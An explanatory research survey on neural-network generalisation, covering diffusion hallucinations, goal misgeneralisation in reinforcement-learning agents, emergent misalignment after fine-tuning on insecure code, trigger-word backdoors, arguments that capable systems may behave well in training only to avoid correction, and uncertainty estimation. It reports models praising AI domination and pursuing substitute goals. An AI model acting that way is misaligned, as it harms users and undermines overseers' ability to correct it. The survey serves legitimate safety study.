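| Model | Training distribution | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Network with the correct C built in | 0.957 | 0.951 |

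The ordinary network could do the task when it trained on random combinations, with a score of 0.931, so it did not lack capacity.

These networks received the true properties of each shape as input, whereas an autoencoder has to infer them from the image. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which it can. The decoder has to draw each object separately and add the drawings, each pixel may depend on only one object at a time, and the combinations in training have to form a convex set. Under these conditions, the decoder draws unseen combinations correctly. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result. Images with occlusion can't be produced by adding separate drawings, because an object in front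 hides part of the one behind it.

Even if the decoder is correct, the encoder may not be, because it was not trained on images with new combinations. The proposed remedy mixes object descriptions from different training images, has the decoder generate an image from the mix, and trains the encoder to recover the descriptions from that image. This supplies training images of the missing combinations without collecting new ones, but the images are correct only if the assumptions about the decoder hold.

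### How a diffusion model makes an image

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, random noise corrupts each image to a varying degree, and a network learns to estimate the noise, which is equivalent to estimating the clean image. To generate a new image, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of it, often over hundreds of steps.

The network's estimate also gives the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density and points in the direction where density rises most steeply. If x is the noisy input, s the standard deviation of the noise and x̂ the best estimate of the clean image, the score is (x̂ − x)/s². Each sampling step moves the image a short way in this direction and usually adds some fresh noise. A diffusion model is therefore a density model, and unlike a network that only predicts outputs from inputs, it should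 put almost no probability in a gap in the training data.

### Samples between clusters

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* that trained models put some probability in the gaps between clusters of training data. They began with single numbers instead of images, drawn from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. After training on 50,000 examples, the model generated 100 million samples, and a small share fell between neighbouring clusters, where it had seen no data. They call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

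Samples in the gaps became rarer with more training data and with more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third cluster from position 3 to position 4, far fewer samples fell between it and its neighbour. They also trained a model on 25 two-dimensional clusters in a square grid, and the stray samples lay between nearest neighbours. Rotating the grid into a diamond rotated the pattern too, so the pattern depended on the layout of the clusters and not on the coordinate axes.

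To see why this happens, treat two of the clusters as single points at 1 and 2. The best estimate of the clean value is then

x̂ = 1 + 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 1.5)/s²)).

| Noise level s | Estimate for x = 1.48 | Estimate for x = 1.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.88 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

As the noise falls, the correct estimate begins to jump suddenly from one cluster to the other. Aithal and colleagues compared the true score with the one the network had learned and found that the network had smoothed out these jumps. Late in the process, a sample near 1.5 should move quickly to one side, but the network pushes it too weakly, so it can stay between the clusters. When the researchers generated samples with the true score instead, none fell there.

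This differs from the support gaps discussed earlier. Gaussian noise can turn any training example into any value, so the noisy inputs have full support, and infinite data would determine the correct estimate everywhere. The error comes from the network's smooth approximation of that estimate. In practice, though, the region around the midpoint between two clusters behaves much like a support gap at low noise levels, as very rare prompts do, because the network gets almost no training examples there. The midpoint is ten standard deviations from each centre, so with no added noise, the density there is less than 10⁻²¹ of its peak.

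### Extra squares and extra fingers

Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on small images with three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half. No training image had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. Averaging pixels can't explain a second clean square, so they looked at the network's internal representation. In a two-dimensional map of one layer, images with two squares appeared between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the results on single numbers.

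Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. They labelled about 130 generated hands, and 40 had the wrong number of fingers. This fault is common in commercial image generators, and poor training images can't be its only cause, because these photographs were clear and showed whole hands. They suggest that mode interpolation is responsible, but in this experiment they did not identify which groups of images the model was interpolating between.

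These errors can build up when a model trains on its own output. In the 25-cluster experiment, each new model learned only from samples that the previous one generated. The samples between clusters became part of the training data, and by the twentieth generation the clusters had almost merged into one.

### Where new images come from

Generators also produce new images that people want, and exact training would prevent this. For a finite training set, the best estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images,

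x̂ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2s²)).

A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would denoise an image by taking a weighted average of its training images. As the noise falls, the nearest training image receives almost all the weight, so the network would only reproduce images from its training set. Anything new comes from the way real networks fall short of that minimum.

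Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, attribute convolutional networks' failure to learn the exact denoiser to their locality and to their translation symmetry, which comes from weight sharing. Suppose the training set has one all-black image and one all-white image. The exact denoiser can produce only these two images. A local denoiser that handles 20 separate patches without comparing them can turn each patch black or white independently, so it can produce 2²⁰ images, or about a million. Translation symmetry allows more variety, because a patch seen only on the left in training can also appear on the right.

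Kamb and Ganguli derive the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It needs no training, although they adjust the patch size at each noise level to match a trained network. Given the same starting noise, it closely predicted the individual images that convolutional networks produced. It was less accurate for networks with attention, which can compare distant parts of an image. The theory describes new images as mosaics of training patches. This suggests that extra fingers appear when the patches are too small to span a hand, because no single patch then constrains the total number of fingers.

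Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) accept that trained denoisers are local but dispute the cause. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, they show that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, is local too, and that this follows from the correlations between pixels in the data. A two-pixel example shows how. If both pixels vary with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the best linear estimate of the first pixel gives the second a weight of

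ρs²/((1 + s²)² − ρ²).

At s = 1, this weight is 0.28 for a close neighbour with ρ = 0.9, but only 0.03 for a distant pixel with ρ = 0.1. At s = 0.1, even the close neighbour's weight is only 0.04, so the useful patch shrinks as the noise falls. On this account, training on images whose distant pixels are strongly correlated should produce a denoiser that relies on distant pixels, even if the network could have learned a local one.

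*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that networks depart from the exact score more in some regions than in others, and that better models match it more closely in some regions while departing from it elsewhere. Geometry gives one reason to expect this. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so adding noise of size s to each number moves the image a distance of about 55s, with very little variation. The noisy versions of each training image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. The network trains on many points in these shells, but a partly denoised new image can lie outside all of them.

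## How do language models and trained agents act in cases their training did not settle?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning is a network that chooses actions based on its observations, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. If two aims earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward does not distinguish between them. When the aims conflict in a new situation, the agent's inductive bias determines which one its actions serve.

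### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple video game called CoinRun to build such a case. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward and ends the level. The layout varied across the 100,000 training levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in all of them.

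When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities outside the training distribution but appears to pursue something other than the reward. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would show a failure of capability instead.

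To make the distinction precise, the researchers calculate the probability that a path came from something heading for a goal, rather than from a fixed rule reacting to whatever lay directly in front of it. The probability of the goal explanation was 0.9999 for paths through a grid to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

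The CoinRun training data also fitted a third aim, "go to the wall". To test it, the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, and it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The network also includes a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The same reward had thus produced different substitute aims in the critic and in the part of the network that chooses actions.

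Three more experiments separated other aims that training had tied together:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

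In the second row, the training data never separated colour from shape, so neither choice contradicts it. In the third, collecting every key was a good strategy while keys were scarce. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or give more frequent signs of progress, as collecting keys does.

The CoinRun agent went for the coin far more reliably when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins, and a larger share helped further. These levels come from inside the gap, so they directly separate going for the coin from running to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the new levels need not cover the whole gap. After training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, their agent also coped with coins elsewhere. Such data rule out "run to the end" but still fit "go to the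 coin if it is in the last fifth", so inductive bias must have favoured the more general rule. The maze agent needed more variety. As Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region that could contain the cheese, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Even without randomly placed coins in training, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have. This doesn't prove that the agent was partly pursuing the coin. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a 3.63% advantage for its own standard agent and suggests that this agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

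### Pretraining sets the bias of fine-tuning

The CoinRun agents learned from scratch, but a language model starts fine-tuning with weights already trained on an enormous amount of text. As in the earlier two-weight model, training leaves part of that starting point unchanged. A language model has billions of weights and may be fine-tuned on only a few thousand examples, so most of its behaviour on prompts outside those examples comes from pretraining.

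The starting weights also affect how corrections spread to other inputs, because the neural tangent kernel depends on them. If pretraining has made a model process two kinds of prompt in similar ways, fine-tuning on one kind will tend to change its answers to the other.

A common fine-tuning method called LoRA shows this in a simple form. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it. In the smallest version, a layer that used to turn its internal values x into Wx now produces

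Wx + (v·x)u.

Training can set only the direction v that triggers the change and the direction u that the layer adds. If a prompt's internal values overlap with v, the layer adds some amount of u, whatever the prompt is about.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless case. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in an earlier century. The training examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "write like someone from that period". The pretrained model could draw on older texts, in which those names occur together with the period's views on other subjects, but a network with random weights could not have learned those views from a list of bird names.

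### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can spread harmful behaviour in the same way, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, and the answers never mentioned the flaw.

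On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers to ordinary questions also changed, and some claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. To measure this, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and filter out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original 0%. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, the most recent model they tested, and close to zero for weaker models.

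Three control datasets did not have this effect:

- Secure code in answer to the same kind of request.
- The same insecure code, but with a user who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.
- Answers that complied with harmful requests. Models trained on these complied more often but did not become broadly misaligned.

These results come from ten training runs with the original data and six with each control. The second control is the most informative because it used the same code as the original data. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model's behavior depends on the intent the answers appear to show. Undisclosed flaws fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", whereas flaws supplied on request fit "do what the user asks", which the model already did.

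Training data other than code can produce the same effect. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences. Its continuations included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of these sequences. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, while models trained on sequences generated without that instruction gave almost none. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reached misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

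The effect is stronger when a question more closely resembles the training data. The model trained on numbers was most misaligned when questions had the same format as its training prompts. Requesting answers as Python text raised the rate of misalignment for every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A test in ordinary prose can therefore miss misalignment that appears in another format.

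Response length is another surface feature that matters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this was an effect of response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, further training could push the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They reproduced the original misalignment effect, so their results mainly challenge claims about how permanent or reversible it is.

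### Why the broad rule wins

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice just about medicine or about everything, because both rules fit the examples. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and general solutions of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Summarising their result, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

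One likely reason is that the narrow rule needs an extra part, a condition that switches off the change towards harmful answers outside medicine. If every training example is medical, learning this condition does not lower the loss. Models can learn such conditions, as Betley and colleagues showed by training models that were misaligned only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt.

Several research groups have found internal features through which fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour generally. In an earlier paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in a model's activations whose removal reduces misaligned behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated prompts. If pretraining has already built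 a feature for malicious characters, a small change that strengthens it can improve the model's fit to malicious examples.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules and searched for pairs of runs in which the better-aligned model also had the lower training loss. The largest difference in harmlessness within such a pair was 15.7 points out of 100 on a sample of 24 questions but 2.1 points on the full set of 320, so the apparent alternatives were mostly noise. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were all broadly misaligned. Changing the schedule also leaves the loss function unchanged, so it adds no new training pressure to confine the behaviour to finance.

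The same paper shows that the model's state before fine-tuning partly predicts the result. The researchers recorded the internal values that each test question produced before fine-tuning, then used them to predict how harmless or aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. Test questions whose internal values overlapped more with those of the training prompts also tended to shift more similarly. In one layer near the middle of the network, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. These analyses cover two closely related models and only LoRA training.

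*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper that builds on the insecure-code experiments, offers a rival explanation in its subtitle, *How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs*. If erosion is the cause, fine-tuning wears away the safety training that had suppressed malicious answers, rather than teaching the model to be malicious. Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

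Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which has had no safety training to lose. Fine-tuning on insecure code made it misaligned at a high rate, but fine-tuning on secure code did not. The base model answered everything in code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, which makes it harder to tell misaligned answers from insecure code. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions on two large sets of questions. If fine-tuning had simply undone the safety training, the scores should have matched closely. Instead, the typical scores differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the average correlation across questions was only 0.30.

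### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A language model can also learn from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared this with fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, and then tested the model on facts that followed from the dataset.

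One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of" followed by an invented film title. In the test, the model sees the description and chooses among four names. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was near zero, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With the dataset in the prompt, its accuracy was almost perfect.

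Fine-tuning on "name, then description" teaches the model to predict a description from a name. Sentences that begin with that description never occur in training, so the loss doesn't determine how to finish them. The dataset also included a second group of celebrities, with names and descriptions in both orders, which could have taught the model that the order is reversible. But the fine-tuned model always chose names that had come after descriptions in training, so it did worse than guessing.

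The advantage of the prompt varied between tasks:

| Task | After fine-tuning | With the data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity descriptions | Near zero | Almost perfect |
| Reversed comparisons of invented things | Worse | Better, but by less |
| Conclusions from two linked statements | Above chance | Much better |
| Inferences about a category when only its parent category is known | Poor | Hardly better |

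For the last row, the researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories from real knowledge about animals and objects, but replaced the words with nonsense such as "gruds" for dogs. Fine-tuning on this richer material did produce some correct reversals. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" with help from other facts, such as that eagles have wings. The prompt contained only an eighth of these documents, because longer prompts made the model less accurate, but prompting still gave better results overall than fine-tuning.

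The comparison suggests that how a fact affects a model's answers to new questions depends on whether the model receives it in the prompt or through fine-tuning, even when the wording is the same. When the researchers added the model's own inferences from the prompt to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning often did better than the prompt alone.

### What should we expect of untested goals?

The CoinRun agent and the insecure-code models both followed rules that their developers did not want. Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems will do the same, and about which arguments could settle the question.

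Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that simplicity bias can favour dangerous solutions. They use singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models whose parameters the data do not determine uniquely. A Bayesian learner weighs a solution by how well it fits and by how many nearby parameter settings fit about as well. For a solution u with average loss ℓ(u) on n examples, the logarithm of its weight is roughly

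−n·ℓ(u) − λ(u)·log n,

where λ(u) is a measure of complexity. Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex, aligned one, but its λ is lower by 10. The learner prefers the simple solution as long as n/log n is below 10/0.001 = 10,000, which means up to about 117,000 examples. With more data, it prefers the aligned solution.

The formula gives a worse result in a support gap, where two solutions that fit the training data equally well differ only in the second term. The preference for the simpler one then grows with more data and never reverses. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect aligned behaviour to be the complex option because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that produces compliant behaviour on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters.

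The theory describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent, though the paper cites an experiment in which small Transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as the theory suggests. The simpler solution generalised, and the more complex one memorised the training tasks. So the argument also depends on misaligned behaviour being simpler for the network in question, which nobody has measured for a realistic set of values.

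Another argument for concern is based on counting possible goals. Many goals would lead a capable system to behave well during training, if only to avoid correction, but very few are what its developers intended. If we have no reason to think any of these goals is more likely than the others, the system will probably end up with an unintended one. In their 2024 essay *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise, because functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs vastly outnumber those that succeed.

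The experiments by Mingard and colleagues support this reply, since trained networks did much better on simple targets than a function chosen at random from those that fitted the data. The CoinRun results also support it, because the agent behaved the same way across training runs with different random seeds, even though countless odd goals fit its training levels.

This refutes any argument based on counting all goals as equally likely, but not the argument from singular learning theory, in which solutions are weighted by how much of the parameter space they occupy. It also does not guarantee that training will favour the intended goal, since the CoinRun agent was consistently biased towards the wrong one.

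Pretraining makes both helpful and harmful behaviour harder to forecast. If a model already represents helpful behaviour well, a small change may make it helpful across many subjects, just as a small change made other models harmful. In support of this, Betley and colleagues cite evidence that further training on a modest number of harmless examples reduced misalignment considerably, even when the examples came from a different narrow subject.

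A more sceptical view is that no current theory can predict which solution a network will learn. The idea that training favours simpler solutions yields predictions only if we can measure the kind of simplicity that training favours. The parity of a few bits has a very short description, but networks often struggle to learn it from examples. The rules that determine a protein's shape seem far more complicated, yet networks predict those shapes well. A useful measure would have to rate parity as complex and protein folding as simple before anyone trained the network.

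Researchers have a poor record of predicting how models act in cases their training did not settle, which supports the sceptics. Betley and colleagues report that emergent misalignment surprised even researchers in the field, and Langosco and colleagues leave open which substitute goals agents are most likely to learn. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues agree that there is no current basis for confidence in aligning advanced systems, but they take this as a reason to develop the theory. Some researchers would rely on testing instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond that engineers improved steam engines by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a forecast by making predictions from internal values, but they had to fit their method to the answers of models that were already misaligned.

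## Can a network tell that an input lies in a gap?

A network multiplies by its weights and applies its activation functions in the same way for every input, and no step compares the input with the training examples. After training on the V, a network returns one number at x = 0.5, where it had plenty of examples, and another at x = 1.5, where it had none, and you cannot tell from the two numbers alone which input was in the gap.

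A classifier seems to offer more, because it returns a probability for each class. It first computes a score f_k(x) for every class k, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σᵣ exp(f_r(x)).

A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. The probabilities always sum to 1, even when the input belongs to none of the classes.

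### ReLU classifiers grow more confident with distance

Suppose a classifier is trained on inputs x between −2 and 2, with class A to the left of zero and class B to the right, and learns the scores −x/2 for A and x/2 for B. Its confidence in the predicted class is then 1/(1 + exp(−|x|)), which is 88% at x = 2, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10, so it is more confident outside the range of its training data than anywhere inside it.

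In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the same thing happens in ReLU classifiers of any depth. Confidence tends to 100% along almost every ray from the origin. Far enough out, every class's score changes linearly, so the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so confidence grows with that margin. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical slopes there, which is very likely in a normally trained network.

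Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. With a constant of 10, the classifier in the example still reaches 99.995%, but at x = 100 instead of x = 10. Switching to a radial basis function network does remove the problem. Each score is then a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from the data, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and the confidence falls to about 1/K for K classes.

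To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger constants until trained classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, which happened for every image. The median constant was 1.5 for a classifier of MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the multiplied images had pixel values outside the valid range, and the theorem does not apply directly to inputs with a limited range. But when the researchers forced the pixels back into range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

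They then trained classifiers to give equal probabilities to noise images, including noise that they had altered to raise the confidence as far as possible. The average confidence of the CIFAR-10 classifiers changed as follows:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
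| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. The noise images are training data from inside the gap. Training on them also affected results on house numbers, but not on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the original training images. Multiplying noise by a large enough constant could still produce 99.9% confidence, although the median constant required rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

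Hein and colleagues cite reports of density models assigning high densities to inputs unlike anything they were supposed to model. This undermines the models' apparent advantage as detectors, which is that they should give inputs in a gap almost no probability.

### Doubt as disagreement between functions

A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over parameter settings instead of a single setting. The distribution before training is the prior. Training gives more weight to settings that fit the data well, and the result is the posterior. The network's reported uncertainty at an input is the spread of the outputs that settings from the posterior give there.

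In a support gap, that spread depends on the prior. Suppose the allowed functions for the V data are |x − 1.5| + c·t(x), where t is the tent from the earlier example, which is 0.5 high at x = 1.5. Let the prior for c be a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s. Every value of c fits both arms exactly, so training leaves this distribution unchanged. The reported standard deviation at x = 1.5 is s/2, which is 0.05 if s is 0.1 and 5 if s is 10.

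The prior is an inductive bias, and it determines the network's estimated uncertainty as well as its prediction. Few users consider gaps when choosing it. A common choice is a standard normal distribution for every weight. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior gives the output a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training.

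### A partial repair for distant inputs

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, applied this idea to classifiers with two classes. Let f(x) be the difference between the two scores and v(x) its variance under a bell-curve distribution over the weights. The confidence is then approximately 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), with

z(x) = f(x) / √(1 + (π/8)·v(x)).

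In the two-class example, the score difference is wx with w = 1. If w instead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of τ, then v(x) = τ²x². The top and bottom of the fraction both grow in proportion to x, so the confidence approaches a limit below 100%.

| τ | Confidence at x = 2 | At x = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| 2 | 68% | 69% | 69% |

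The predicted class never changes, because z has the same sign as f. But the table shows that a value of τ large enough to substantially lower the confidence at x = 10 also lowers it at x = 2, where the training data support the answer.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that treating only the last layer this way is enough. They mainly used a Laplace approximation, which centres a bell curve on the trained weights and makes it wider in directions where the loss is flatter. A wider prior lowers confidence further. They chose the prior's width partly by its effect on predictions for noise images, so the amount of doubt depended on those images as well as the training data.

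On noise images scaled up by a factor of 100, ordinary two-class classifiers had an average confidence of at least 98.8%, compared with 51–68% for the last-layer method. The last-layer method also lowered confidence on familiar images, from 99.9% to 79.4% in the MNIST task. The theorem covers only two classes, and the last-layer method failed in one test with all ten digits, where it was still 99.9% confident on noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000. Applying the method to every layer lowered this to 55.6%.

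Even with two classes, the limit usually stays above 50%, the value for complete uncertainty, because the variance grows only with the square of the distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The score grows too slowly to offset this, so the confidence falls to the level of a random guess.

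### Error bars between two clusters

Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical for most networks, so engineers approximate it, and the approximation can lose the uncertainty that the exact posterior would show in a gap. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) compared four methods in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units and noisy samples of a sine wave whose inputs lay in two separate clusters.

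| Method | How it represents the weights | Error bars between the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Many samples from close to the exact posterior | Wider than at the data |
| Linearised Laplace | A bell curve around the trained weights, with the network treated as linear in them | Wider |
| Full-covariance variational inference | A fitted bell curve in which weights can vary together | Wider, but slightly too wide at the data |
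| Mean-field variational inference | A fitted bell curve in which every weight varies independently | About the same as at the data |

The mean-field method is popular because it works for large networks, but it treats the weights as independent, and the tent shows why that is a problem. To change c, a network has to change three output weights in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1, so that the changes cancel beyond x = 2. If the three weights vary independently, each with standard deviation s, the changes no longer cancel. The output's standard deviation is then 0.5s at x = 1.5, in the middle of the gap, but 2.7s at x = 3, where the network has to fit the data. If s is small enough to keep the standard deviation at x = 3 down to 0.1, the standard deviation at x = 1.5 is less than 0.02.

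Foong and colleagues prove a general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights wᵢ. If aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i and b is the output bias, the variance is

Σᵢ Var(wᵢ)·max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).

Each term is convex in x, so the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points. Foong and colleagues show that this limit also holds for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off hidden units at random and measures how much the output varies. When the input weights vary independently too, the limit is looser and covers only some lines through the input space. For example, on a line segment through the origin, the variance at a point closer to the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. These limits remain even with a better optimiser or a different prior.

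Networks with two hidden layers can represent any continuous pattern of error bars under either method, but training does not always find a suitable one. Foong and colleagues saw similar failures in deeper networks. But *Liberty or Depth* (2020) shows mean-field error bars widening in the gap as networks get deeper. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a clear widening with three layers, though less than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

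Standard tests can miss the problem because they choose test examples at random from the whole dataset. Foong and colleagues instead sorted real datasets by one input at a time, removed the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. On two datasets, about energy use and naval engines, mean-field networks did about as badly as ordinary ones. Both assigned the true outputs far lower probabilities than linearised Laplace did. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on randomly chosen test examples and avoided a catastrophic result on the gaps. But it had trouble with ReLU units, and the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

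### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

A simpler method is to train several networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The networks in such an ensemble usually share an architecture, an optimiser and a training set. Any bias from these shifts all the predictions in the same direction, so it does not show up as disagreement.

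In the earlier x² example, when the bias terms were penalised, only one way of filling the gap minimised the total penalty. If all the ensemble's members learn that function, they predict −1 at the centre, where the true value is 0, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty. Without the penalty on bias terms, many functions tie for the minimum, so the members' predictions could differ. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore depends on how training breaks ties, even though the data are the same in both cases.

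Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, observed this kind of agreement when ReLU networks extrapolated the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, the ensemble's error was 2.42, but its members' disagreement was only 9% as large. Another ensemble had the calculation of r built in. Its error at new angles was just 0.046, which was smaller than its members' disagreement. At new distances its error rose to 4.88, and the disagreement was not a reliable warning of error.

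### Does only the true rule generalise?

In the same September 2026 preprint, Rocha and colleagues make the much broader claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes at prediction time has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A fitted approximation doesn't meet this condition, however accurate it is on the training data. They also argue that only a model that uses an exact rule can identify the unfamiliar inputs for which its training data determine the answer.

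Their test uses the function sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lie in a quarter ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test queries lie between 2.2 and 4 units. Since x² + y² = r² and a sine repeats every 2π, some distant queries have the same answer as points in the training range. At r = 3, for example, r² is 9, and 9 − 2π is about 2.72, which falls inside the training range of 1 to 4.84. The test region therefore divides into bands:

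| Distance from the origin | Answer follows from the data and the repetition |
|---|---|
| 2.2 to 2.70 | No |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | Yes |
| 3.34 to 3.68 | No |
| 3.68 to 4 | Yes |

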